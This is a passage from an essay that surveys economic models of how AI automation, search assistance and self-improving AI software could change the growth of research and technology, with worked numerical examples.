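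Now suppose that AI stops taking over tasks when people still do 5% of them, which happens after nearly 22 years. The human limit then stops rising at 1/0.05² = 400 times its starting value. The extra growth ends, leaving technology at 7.4 times (the cube root of 400) the level it would have reached without AI.

| Year | Growth if the share keeps halving | Growth if it stops at 5% | Technology compared with no AI, if it stops at 5% |
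|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | same |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.05 times |
| 10 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 2.6 times |
| 30 | 9.2% | 2.8% | 4.2 times |
| 40 | 9.2% | 1.5% | 4.9 times |
| 60 | 9.2% | 0.8% | 5.6 times |
| Long run | 9.2% | fades to zero | 7.4 times |

In the third column, growth declines to zero because the number of researchers is constant, so growth would also decline to zero without AI.

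The two histories have the same growth rate for more than 21 years because they differ only in what happens to the last 5% of tasks. To keep growth at 9%, AI must go from doing 95% of tasks to 97.5% in five years, the same time it took to go from zero to 50%. If the last tasks are much harder to hand over to AI than the first, the gain is very large but happens only once.

This also takes an enormous amount of AI labour. When people do 5% of the tasks, research input reaches half of the human limit only with about 360 researcher equivalents of AI per human researcher, and 90% only with about 3,250. After that, AI labour has to quadruple every five years to keep up. If it only doubled every five years, it would limit research more tightly than human labour does, and technology would grow by 4.6% a year in the long run.

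Growth in this example also depends on how strong the bottlenecks are and on whether researchers can move to the remaining tasks. If they can't, the human limit loses the benefit of having more people per task, and its exponent is −σ/(1 − σ) instead of −1/(1 − σ). With the human-only share halving every five years and β still at 3, long-run growth is:

| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers move to the remaining tasks | Researchers stay at their old tasks |
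|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | 4.6% | none |
| σ = 0.3 | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| σ = 1/2 | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| σ = 2/3 | 13.9% | 9.2% |

Over several decades, new scientists can train for whatever work is left, so the middle column is the better guide to the long run. Even when tasks must be done in fixed proportions, so that speeding up some of them is useless if nobody moves to the others, the gain is lasting if people do move. Strong bottlenecks make the lasting gain smaller but don't rule it out.

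The example still overstates AI's effect, because it assumes unlimited AI labour and people who can switch tasks at once. Charles Jones expects economic growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which would delay the large gains.

Automation need not advance steadily either. In one simulation of goods production, Aghion and colleagues alternate thirty years in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks with thirty years in which they take over none. In the example above, pausing automation half of the time would halve the average long-run growth rate, to 4.6%. The gain would still last as long as automation always resumed.

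### When progress drives itself

In the models so far, something outside the field keeps lowering the share of research tasks that only humans can do and increasing AI labour. Tadepalli instead holds the numbers of researchers and computers fixed, so further gains can come only from better AI technology, which AI research itself produces. He asks whether AI progress would speed up under these conditions.

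Older models of this feedback add up all research labour into one total. He objects that such a total treats quantity as a replacement for quality. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore gives AI progress two separate effects:

- μ (capability): a 1% rise in the level of technology shrinks the human-only share by μ%.
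- η (efficiency): a 1% rise in the level of technology raises the AI labour that each computer supplies by η%.

Under these definitions, AI becomes more capable only when it can do a task that previously required a person. A model that starts to write better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, because it could already do the task, though most people would call it more capable.

With L fixed, a 1% rise in technology raises the human limit by μ/(1 − σ)% and AI labour by η%. In the long run research input follows the smaller of these two numbers, which plays the role of k in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration from the first section, λk > β. Both numbers must therefore pass the test:

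λμ > (1 − σ)β and λη > β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and σ = 1/2, acceleration requires μ above 1.5 and η above 3. Some combinations show how each condition can fail alone:

| μ | η | Rise in human limit per 1% of technology | Rise in AI labour per 1% of technology | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2% | 5% | falls |
| 5 | 2 | 10% | 2% | falls |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3% | 3% | constant |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 4% | rises |

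In the first row, AI quickly becomes more efficient at the tasks it can do, but too few new tasks come within its reach. The tasks left to people then take up a growing share of the effective cost of research, and progress slows to the pace at which people can do them. In the second row, AI soon becomes able to do almost everything, but AI labour is scarce because a nearly fixed supply has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of artificial researchers. Without them, research again depends on a fixed workforce, and growth fades.

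Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure μ, η or β on its own. But the conditions can be restated in a form that doesn't depend on the unit. With λ = 1, the idea production function implies that A^β grows in proportion to all the research ever done. The efficiency condition then requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double the AI labour that the same computers supply, and the capability condition requires it to more than double the human limit. At σ = 1/2, the capability condition holds if the human-only share falls by more than 29% with each doubling. Tadepalli estimates both rates for AI research and finds efficiency very close to its threshold and capability more comfortably above its own.

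Failing these conditions does not reduce AI's contribution to a one-time gain, because in practice neither people nor computers are fixed. Suppose that the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, AI labour is abundant and μ is only 0.75, half of what acceleration would require. The human limit grows by 3% plus 1.5 times the growth of technology. With β = 3 and λ = 1, steady growth has to satisfy

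g = (3% + 1.5g)/3

which gives g = 2%. Without AI it would be 1%. The feedback is too weak to keep itself going, but it doubles the effect of a growing workforce for as long as the workforce grows.

On the other hand, his model leaves out feedback loops that exist in real economies. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include two: advances in one research sector help others, and higher output pays for more research. Together, these loops can overcome diminishing returns even when a single loop could not. In their model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

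Tadepalli, however, counts only the computers that run artificial researchers. AI research also needs computers for experiments, and he names a shortage of these as one of the biggest potential obstacles to acceleration. Similarly, meeting both conditions in biology would not help much if AI could plan unlimited experiments but laboratories could not carry them out. Experiments would have to count as human-only tasks or as a third limit.

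### Why the share might shrink steadily

Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the human-only share declines at a steady proportional rate. They take the speed of automation as given because they think economists don't yet know enough to explain it. There are two later arguments for why the decline could be steady.

One model, by Tadepalli, starts from the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Tadepalli ranks research tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He also assumes that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length reduces the share of longer tasks by the same proportion. For example, if half of all working hours go into tasks longer than a day, a quarter into tasks longer than two days and an eighth into tasks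 longer than four, each doubling of the time horizon halves the human-only share. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals would then produce exactly the constant-fraction path.

This argument makes steady decline less arbitrary, but it relies heavily on the assumption that length is what makes a task hard for AI. Preparing a tissue sample may take only an hour, but a language model with a time horizon of a month still can't do it. If such work made up a fifth of research in some field, the human-only share would shrink steadily for a while and then level off at 20%, however long the time horizon became.

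The other argument is about prices, which determine whether a person or a machine does a task in Benjamin Jones's model. One can imagine a machine for every task, though most are too poor or too expensive to use. The machine share is then the share of tasks that a machine can do for less than a researcher's wage. When computing becomes cheaper or researchers' salaries rise, this share grows, even if AI has gained no new abilities. Efficiency gains can therefore also shrink the human-only share, although Tadepalli's formulas treat the two as separate effects. But a change in prices cannot automate a task at which AI produces no useful work.

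### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy, including the production of ideas, and let both people and machines improve over time. They classify the possible outcomes by what happens at the task where machines have the greatest disadvantage.

In their first case, machines can never do some of the tasks, say 5%. Their examples include comforting a confused elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. However good machines become at everything else, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the tasks left to them. For research, this corresponds to the column of the halving example in which the share stops at 5%. The gain may be huge and may take decades to arrive, but it happens only once.

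At the other extreme, machines take over every task by some date. People then no longer limit growth, which explodes in this model.

The outcome is hardest to predict in the intermediate case, where the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The constant-fraction path falls into this case. Jones and Tonetti constructed some examples with finite growth and others with explosive growth. For the version they study most closely, they derive a number, Φ, that determines which occurs. Φ is larger when ideas are easier to find (λ/β is higher), when new ideas improve people and machines more, and when machines account for a larger share of spending.

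If Φ is below 1, the economy settles at steady growth, and income per person grows at a rate of

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With population growth of 1% a year, income grows by 1% a year if Φ is 0.5, by 4% if it is 0.8 and by 9% if it is 0.9. If Φ is exactly 1, growth can continue with a constant population. Above 1, it explodes even without population growth. So a small error in estimating Φ hardly matters when it is near 0.5 but makes long-run forecasts almost worthless when it is near 1.

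I doubt that the intermediate case can last forever in research. If the human-only share halves every five years, people do less than a thousandth of the work after 50 years. A list of a few hundred research tasks can't be divided that finely. At some point, either AI takes over the last task or a core of tasks remains that it can't do. The constant-fraction model is more convincing for the decades before that point, which could bring much faster growth for the rest of most living people's lives.

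### New tools that create human tasks

All of these models assume that each task AI takes over shrinks the share of tasks left to humans. But new technology also creates tasks. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* gives prompt engineering and producing synthetic training data as examples of tasks that AI created. In research, someone may have to check a thousand AI-generated hypotheses that nobody would have written down before.

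Aghion and colleagues describe a model of the whole economy, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which researchers can either automate an old task or invent a new one. If they invent tasks as fast as they automate them, the fraction of tasks that are automated stays constant. A BBVA OpenMind essay points out that this balance lasts only if new labour-intensive tasks keep arriving.

For research, even a slow arrival of new human tasks would make a great difference. Go back to the example in which AI halves the human-only share every five years, which means taking over about 14% of the remaining human tasks each year. Now let the list of research tasks grow by 1% a year, with people doing every new task at first. Suppose also that the new tasks are useful enough to make up for the extra work they cause, so that only the human-only share matters. The share stops falling when new tasks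 arrive as fast as AI takes over old ones:

human-only share = 1%/(1% + 13.9%) = 6.7%

The human limit then levels off at about 220 times its starting value, and technology ends up about 6 times higher than without AI. The gain in this example happens only once, even though AI never stops taking over tasks and no task is permanently beyond it.

Jones and Tonetti reply that when every task is essential, adding one can easily reduce output, just as adding a step to a project can. They therefore treat new methods as better ways of doing old tasks, which people adopt only if they are cheaper. On this view, writing a prompt is part of a new way to analyse data or search the literature, not a new research task. They also tried a version in which new products require new tasks, but it was far more complicated and many of its predictions were the same.

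Their reply works well for tasks that exist only because of a tool. A laboratory won't use AI to generate hypotheses if checking them costs more than they are worth. The reply works less well when a new instrument lets researchers ask a new kind of question. Astronomers who build a gravitational-wave detector take on work that no earlier astronomer did, and do so willingly because of what they can learn.

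The outcome then depends on how long people keep the new tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that learns each task from data about that task and similar ones. People have an advantage at a new task because no data on it exist yet, but doing the task produces the data that later let AI take it over. If the task closely resembles older ones, AI may be competent at it almost from the start. In this model, the outcome depends on how fast new tasks appear compared with how much AI can learn from similar tasks.

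In the example with 1% new tasks a year, suppose AI can do nine out of ten of them as soon as they appear. The human-only share then falls to 0.7% instead of 6.7%, and technology ends up about 28 times higher than without AI instead of 6 times. This is still a one-time gain, because a constant flow of new human-only tasks keeps the share from falling to zero. For a lasting speedup, AI would have to get steadily better at taking on unfamiliar tasks, so that this flow fell toward zero.

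Faster science may also create new research tasks more quickly. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), the number of tasks grows through a process like the one that produces knowledge, so more innovation can bring more new tasks. If research works the same way, a burst of AI-assisted discovery would create some of the human work that later slows research down.

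## Models in which AI helps search for ideas

In the models so far, AI does tasks that people used to do, but it can also help people decide what to try. Drug developers can choose from about 10^60 molecules, according to *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026), a set of slides for a talk. They can test only a tiny fraction of these, so an AI model that predicts which ones will work can save years of testing. Economists who model this kind of search disagree about how long the gain lasts, mostly because they make different assumptions about how past discoveries affect later ones.

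### Four stages of a discovery

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages. In their main example, a team wants a drug that binds to a faulty protein. The team needs a question (no such drug exists), an idea (what kind of molecule might bind), a design (one particular molecule) and a test. Each stage has its own productivity:

- Questions: the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period.
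- Ideas: the chance that it then finds an idea worth pursuing, which rises with the number of existing ideas.
- Designs: the chance that a design passes its test.
- Tests: the number of tests a scientist runs per period.

Research productivity, δ in the idea production function, is the product of the four. If a better AI model raises the chance that a molecule binds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, δ becomes ten times as large, however slow the other stages are. The formula for combining tasks gives much smaller gains. With four equally important tasks, and no change in the output of the others, they are:

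| Formula | One stage 10 times as productive | One stage 100 times | All four stages 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of four stages | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| σ = 1 | 1.78 | 3.16 | 10 |
| σ = 1/2 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 10 |
| σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |

The large gain in the first row depends on what happens to the scientists whom AI frees from testing. Suppose each scientist runs 10 tests a year and 1 design in 1,000 works. A team then needs 100 scientists to expect one success a year. If AI raises the success rate to 1 in 100, 10 scientists are enough. In the model, a small team finds questions and ideas as often as a large one, so the other 90 scientists can form nine new teams, and the field makes ten times as many discoveries. This is plausible if good questions are plentiful. But if they are scarce, the new teams will have little to test, and a shortage of questions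 will limit progress.

Oettl, one of the three economists behind the model, describes such a limit in drug discovery. He argues that AI has transformed the design stage and that the bottleneck has moved to clinical trials, which take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. The product formula cannot represent this shift because it counts only one kind of test. An AI model that finds molecules that bind reduces the number of laboratory tests needed, but it reduces the number of clinical trials needed only if those molecules are also more likely to be safe and effective in people. Oettl expects software to face fewer such limits because developers can also run the tests on a computer.

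### Why the gain lasts in this model

A team looks for new ideas by combining existing ones. With A existing ideas there are 2^A − 1 possible combinations, so just 20 ideas give more than a million. If teams could search even a small fixed fraction of these, progress would explode. Agrawal and colleagues note that models of this kind very easily produce explosive growth, and they rule it out by assuming that the number of combinations a team can search rises only in proportion to the number of existing ideas. The chance of finding a new idea is then also proportional to A, so β is 0.

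Any improvement in any stage therefore raises growth permanently. A tenfold improvement in designs would raise it from 2% to 20% a year, while Agrawal and colleagues would call even a rise to 4% transformational. At β = 3, the same improvement would only make technology 2.15 times (the cube root of 10) as high in the long run as it would otherwise be. Agrawal and colleagues say they chose strong assumptions to keep the model simple and consistent with Romer's, so the model is no evidence that the gain will last.

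Even within the model, β can't stay at 0 forever. The chance of finding an idea is proportional to A only while that chance is small, and it can't exceed 1. Once teams nearly always find an idea, more knowledge no longer helps them find more. A scientist's successful tests in a year also can't outnumber the tests they run. Unless scientists run ever more tests, discoveries per scientist must level off, and β is then 1. A single improvement in AI then gives a one-time gain in percentage terms.

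Agrawal and colleagues also accept the evidence from Bloom and colleagues that research productivity has been falling. In their formula, this means at least one stage has become less productive, but the formula does not show why. How long the benefit from AI lasts depends on the reason. If designs become less likely to work because scientists have already found the easy ones, a tenfold gain from AI uses up the remaining easy ones faster and then fades. If tests have become slower because of regulation, further discoveries don't slow them more, so the same gain could keep growth ten times as high as it would otherwise have been.

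### Scientists who know how to use AI

*Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents a model in which AI replaces no workers and better AI helps only those who can use it. Some workers are AI experts, who know both their own field and how to use AI, while ordinary workers know only their field. As AI improves, it becomes useful for more tasks, and AI experts take these over from ordinary workers. *AI in Science* applies this model to scientists.

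Let τ be the share of tasks where AI is usable and u the share of scientists who are AI experts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that AI experts are five times as productive as ordinary scientists at every task where AI is usable. Since σ is 1 in this model, research productivity is proportional to

5^τ × (u/τ)^τ × ((1 − u)/(1 − τ))^(1−τ)

The first factor is the advantage of using AI. The other two measure the number of scientists of each kind per task. When τ rises, experts are spread over more tasks and ordinary scientists are concentrated on fewer.

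Suppose AI progress raises the share of research tasks AI can be used for from 20% to 30%. Research productivity rises by 5% if 10% of scientists are AI experts, and by 14% if 20% are. The gain is smaller with fewer experts because they are scarce and their pay rises from 2.3 to 3.9 times that of ordinary scientists, so giving them another task saves little even though they do it five times as well. If 20% of scientists are experts, they end up earning only 1.7 times as much as ordinary scientists.

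Training more experts therefore makes each advance in AI more valuable. Whether the gain lasts depends on β. In the version for science, β is again 0, so the 14% is a lasting increase in the growth rate. At β = 3, it would instead leave the level of technology 4.5% higher in the long run.

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that made AI more useful in the social sciences and humanities. Oettl's preliminary evidence shows that over the following years, the share of AI experts grew faster in subfields that already had many of them. This fits the model, but the data measure how many experts there were, not how much they discovered, and experts may simply attract other experts.

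In a second model by Agrawal and colleagues, everyone can use AI, but workers differ in their other skills. AI can do harm in this model by drawing people away from tasks that need them. In materials science, for example, AI may attract researchers to designing new compounds and leave too few to make them. If two tasks are equally important and three quarters of the scientists work on one of them, research input is 13% lower than with an even split.

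### Improvements within AI's reach

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) centres on the difference between easy and hard discoveries, which none of the models above includes. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compare possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. AI is a cheap robot that quickly picks the low apples but can't reach the high ones, while people are slower but can reach them all. For instance, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI systems contributed improvements of about 1% each, such as replacing slow loops in the code, while a new training method that people had developed cut the time by 21%.

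Let h be the share of improvements within AI's reach. People find undiscovered improvements at a rate r_H per dollar and AI finds those within its reach at a rate r_A. After spending x_H on people and x_A on AI, the share of improvements still undiscovered is

e^(−r_H x_H) × (1 − h + h e^(−r_A x_A))

The first factor is what people working without AI would have left. The second is AI's contribution, which can't fall below 1 − h however much AI labour a laboratory buys.

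For example, suppose AI can reach 40% of the improvements. People find 1% of what remains per million dollars, and AI finds 10% of what remains within its reach. Starting from an untouched problem, AI alone achieves the following:

| Spending on AI | Improvements still undiscovered | Human research with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 75% | $29 million |
| $18 million | 67% | $41 million |
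| $36 million | 61% | $49 million |
| $72 million | 60% | $51 million |
| no limit | 60% | $51 million |

The first $18 million does the work of $41 million of human research, but the next $18 million adds only $8 million. The laboratory should switch to people when another dollar of AI finds no more than another dollar of human research, which happens at

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[h(r_A − r_H)/((1 − h) r_H)]

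or $17.9 million in the example. This amount is the same whether people have already found many improvements or none. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that AI agents in early 2026 could advance a well-studied optimisation problem by the equivalent of somewhere between a week and a month of skilled human work. Running the agent twice would not double that.

After AI's contribution, people still find 1% of what remains per million dollars. So one generation of AI gives the field a head start worth a fixed amount of human research, here at most $51 million. This gain is even less durable than the one-time gains in earlier sections. Cunningham and Shetty connect their model to the idea production function, in which A^β is proportional to all the research ever done (with λ = 1). At β = 3, a head start of $51 million puts technology 8% ahead in a field with $200 million of past human research. By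 the time human research reaches $2 billion, the lead has shrunk to 0.8%. By contrast, doubling research productivity leaves technology 26% higher permanently.

### What happens as the reach rises

Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of AI to reach higher and pick another layer of improvements. In the example, the total contribution of AI, again in terms of human research, would be:

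| Share within AI's reach | Total contribution of AI |
|---|---|
| 40% | $51 million |
| 70% | $120 million |
| 85% | $190 million |
| 92.5% | $259 million |

Every halving of the share beyond AI's reach adds the equivalent of $69 million of human research. If the share halves once a year, AI contributes as much as a team of people with a constant budget of $69 million a year. But if human research grows by 3% a year, AI's contribution becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total, and growth returns to its old rate. For growth to stay above that rate, the share would have to halve faster and faster.

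In the task models, the gain was lasting if the share of tasks that only humans could do halved every five years. The apple-picking model gives a different result because AI and people work separately in it. In the task models, AI takes over part of every project, so people can concentrate on the rest and achieve more per hour. In the apple-picking model, AI adds its own discoveries but doesn't make people any faster, and once it can reach everything, people are no longer needed.

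Real research probably lies between the two. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that AI also speeds up human researchers and that each human discovery can let AI find new improvements. In the same training contest, people borrowed a design from computer vision, and later record-holders kept building on it. If every human discovery let AI find further improvements worth half as much, AI would multiply research by 1.5 for as long as people kept making discoveries. At β = 3, technology would be permanently 14% higher than without AI.

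The model also assumes that each generation has a fixed reach. If many copies of an AI, or one copy working for longer, could find improvements that a short run can't, h would rise with spending, and the returns to AI labour would diminish more slowly than in the table.

When AI works on AI research, the improvements it finds can raise its own reach. Suppose each one-point gain in reach leads to improvements that raise the next generation's reach by a further 0.8 points. An initial gain of one point is then followed by gains of 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, and the total approaches 5 points. If each point instead leads to 1.25 further points, every gain is larger than the one before, and progress accelerates without human help. Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each extra point of reach leads to more than one further point.

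Whether AI meets this condition can change over time, because it depends on how many improvements lie just beyond AI's current reach. Progress could accelerate when there are many, then stop accelerating when AI reaches a point where there are few. Cunningham and Shetty call this part of their work a proof of concept, and they leave out the computing power needed for experiments.

### AI as a filter for knowledge

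A researcher can know too little or have too much to read. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, build a model around this trade-off. AI sorts and condenses existing knowledge, and people combine what is left into new ideas. The amount that reaches each researcher is

x = knowledge/level of AI

so better AI means less to take in. Research productivity is highest at some middle value of x. Below it, researchers miss useful connections, and above it, they can't cope with the volume. In terms of the idea production function, β is negative when researchers have too little knowledge, because each discovery then makes the next one easier, and positive when they have too much.

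Growth is steady only if x stays constant, which requires AI to improve as fast as knowledge accumulates. If each 1% rise in technology adds ν% to knowledge and AI improves by m% a year, then

long-run g = m/ν

With ν = 1, the growth rate equals the rate at which AI improves, so AI that improves by 2% a year supports growth of 2%, regardless of the number of researchers. The gain lasts because AI is assumed to improve at a constant rate forever. If AI doubled in quality once and then returned to its old rate of improvement, technology would eventually be twice as high as it would otherwise have been, but it would grow no faster than before. If AI stopped improving, knowledge would accumulate until researchers could no longer cope with it, and growth would gradually fall to zero.

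Faster AI progress can nevertheless make each researcher less productive. Mi and colleagues call this the "AI trap". It occurs at intermediate levels of knowledge, where researchers would benefit from seeing a little more, but faster AI progress leaves them seeing less. Mi and colleagues give the example of grooved pavement, which engineers designed for space shuttle runways and others later used to make highways safer. An AI tool built for road engineers might have discarded a report on runways as irrelevant.

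Long-run growth still rises in the trap, because more people go into research. Suppose AI progress speeds up by half, which raises growth from 2% to 3%, while each researcher becomes 10% less productive. The share of workers in research then has to rise by a factor of 1.5/0.9, for example from 3% to 5%. Mi and colleagues call the lost productivity a waste. However, they calculate the division of workers between research and production that would make people best off given the pace of AI, so on their assumptions no policy could do better by moving workers between them.

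The link between faster AI and faster growth is close to an assumption in this model, because it follows from dividing knowledge by the level of AI, without any assumption about the human brain. The trap is the more informative result, though its size depends on how much useful knowledge AI filters out, which Mi and colleagues do not estimate.

### Nearby and distant ideas

AI may also change which ideas people combine. In Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, firms can combine ideas from similar fields, which often works but yields small advances, or from distant fields, which works less often but yields larger ones. A successful firm has a monopoly until a competitor makes the next discovery. Growth is

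g = discoveries per year × ln(1 + gain per discovery)

Each discovery multiplies knowledge by the same factor, however much there already is. The growth rate is therefore constant for any given share of tasks done by AI, and changing that share changes the growth rate permanently. As in the stage model, this permanence follows from the model's assumptions.

In the model, the lasting change can also be negative. AI makes distant combinations easier, which encourages firms to attempt them. But it also helps competitors, so monopolies end sooner. A bold discovery is especially risky because it creates opportunities for others. In the main simulation, firms become bolder until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and then turn to safer projects. Growth keeps rising throughout because discoveries become more frequent.

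In another simulation, bold discoveries have larger benefits and create more openings for competitors, who can also enter the field more easily. Firms start to play safe when AI does only about 25% of tasks. Growth peaks when AI does around 70% of tasks and then falls. Growth can fall even if discoveries become more frequent, because each one may add less to knowledge. For example, one discovery a year that adds 4% to knowledge produces growth of 3.9% a year, while 1.2 discoveries a year that add 3% each produce only 3.5%.

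Bazzichi and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The shift to safer projects disappears if bold discoveries create no extra openings for competitors. The mechanism also depends on firms competing for monopoly profits, so it applies better to commercial research than to universities, where scientists often gain when others build on their work.

Two models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, give a different result. In these models, AI fills in the gaps between things scientists already know. Moderately capable AI encourages scientists to work close to existing knowledge, and it raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find. Very capable AI encourages them to explore further away, which spreads knowledge more thinly and can slow growth. Powerful AI might therefore slow progress by making research either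 too cautious or too adventurous, and the models alone don't show which is more likely.

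## How replacing researchers differs from assisting them

In the task models, AI does either all of a task or none of it. When AI helps a geneticist analyse data, the models treat the analysis as several smaller tasks, such as writing the code, running it and judging the result, and AI takes over some of them. Assistance in these models therefore means replacing people on some tasks, and it becomes full replacement when no task is left that only humans can do.

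At σ = 1/2 with unlimited AI labour, research input can rise to at most 400 times its original level when AI does 95% of tasks, and to 10,000 times when it does 99%. At 100%, people no longer set any limit. But nothing dramatic has to happen on the day AI takes over the last task, because AI labour may still be scarce. Tadepalli's formula gives the following levels of research input, as multiples of what the researchers could do alone:

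| AI labour per human researcher (in researcher equivalents) | AI does 95% of tasks | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 101 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 386 | 5,050 | 10,001 |
| 1 million | 400 | 9,903 | 1,000,001 |
| unlimited | 400 | 10,000 | no limit |

In the first row, taking over the last 1% of tasks adds nothing, because all available labour is already fully used. The difference appears as AI labour grows. Increasing it from 10,000 researcher equivalents to a million less than doubles research input if people still do 1% of tasks, but multiplies it by 100 if they do none.

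AI labour could well be scarce at first. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first AI able to do every task in AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

### Growth when machines do all the research

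A rich society can't quickly turn extra income into more scientists, but it can buy more computers. Once AI replaces researchers, research input therefore grows with the number and quality of machines instead of the number of people. Better technology raises output, part of that output pays for more machines, and those machines do more research.

Whether this loop accelerates depends on β. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines do all the research but people still make all the goods. If technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1%, and with a constant rate of investment the number of machines eventually rises by 1% too. So k = 1 in the first section's condition for self-sustaining acceleration, λk > β. With λ = 1, growth accelerates if β is below 1.

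Suppose that β is one half, that research input rises in proportion to technology, and that technology is growing by 2% a year when machines take over research. Growth reaches 4% after 50 years, 8% after 75 and 16% after 87½, and the formula gives infinite technology in year 100. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth also rises without bound, but output is finite at every date. Because the Type II result is infinite, something outside the formula must eventually stop the process.

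At β = 3, replacing every researcher does not set off an explosion in this economy. In the first worked example, the number of researchers grew by 3% a year and technology by 1%. Now let machines do all the research, while the workforce that makes goods grows by 3% a year. Output and the number of machines both grow by 3% + g, so

g = (3% + g)/3

which gives g = 1.5%. This is a lasting gain, but a modest one for a society that no longer needs scientists. The calculation assumes that machines never get better at research. If each 1% rise in technology also increased the research done per machine by more than 2%, k would exceed 3 and growth would accelerate after all.

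Replacing the people who make goods has a more dependable effect. If machines can make everything, including more machines, their stock grows faster whenever technology improves. Suppose $1 of machinery produces $0.50 of output a year, and a fifth of that output goes into more machines. The stock of machines then grows by 10% a year, and by 20% once technology has doubled. If the machines also do all the research, research input eventually outgrows any fixed β. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed this literature, likewise conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically on its own, whereas automating research might not.

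Aghion and colleagues also show that an explosion doesn't strictly require full automation. Let p be the share of production tasks that machines do and α, as before, the AI task share in research. If σ is 1 in both, the population is constant and λ = 1, growth explodes when

α > β(1 − p)

If machines do half of each kind of task, β has to be below 1. At β = 3, machines would have to do more than two thirds of production even if they did all the research. Trammell found and corrected a wrong step in the published proof, and the result still holds, but it depends on σ being 1. If σ is below 1 and people keep some fixed share of both kinds of task, their work eventually limits growth.

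Replacement might also lower β. One explanation for falling research productivity is that people have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, which is known as the burden of knowledge. AI can absorb far more than a person, so this burden might hardly affect it. The other explanation is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries, which would hold back AI just as much. Nobody knows how much of β comes from each. If β were 3 and half of it came from the burden of knowledge, β would fall to 1.5 if AI escaped that burden entirely. At σ = 1, machines would then have to do only a third of production, instead of two thirds, for growth to explode.

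### AI that improves its own software

Technology has long had feedback loops, but people have always done part of the work in them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips running better tools for designing chips. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of computers stayed constant. Better software would let the same computers do more research, without new factories or power stations.

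They illustrate the answer with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can now run two AI researchers. Everything then depends on how many papers the next doubling takes:

| Doubling of efficiency | Papers, if each takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers, if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
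| First | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Second | 6 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. If that pattern continued, all the later doublings would fit into the first eight months. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

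Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the idea production function with λ = 1, r equals k/β, so their condition r > 1 means k > β. In Tadepalli's model of partial automation, AI's efficiency and capability both had to grow fast enough. With full automation, only the efficiency condition remains, because there is no human limit left to raise.

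Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare past improvements in software with the growth in the number of researchers. Their central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) and 1.6 for the amount of data AI needs to learn by trial and error. Most of these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Eth and Davidson would put r between 1 and 4 if these were included. They then lower their estimate to between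 0.5 and 2, because growing computing power helped researchers make the past improvements.

That range includes both outcomes, and the data behind it are indirect. The image recognition figure, for instance, measures how much computation it takes to train a system, while the number of AI researchers depends on how much it takes to run one. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of computers can do. A software explosion would therefore end as a one-time gain, though possibly a very large one. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability.

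### Explosive growth before the last task

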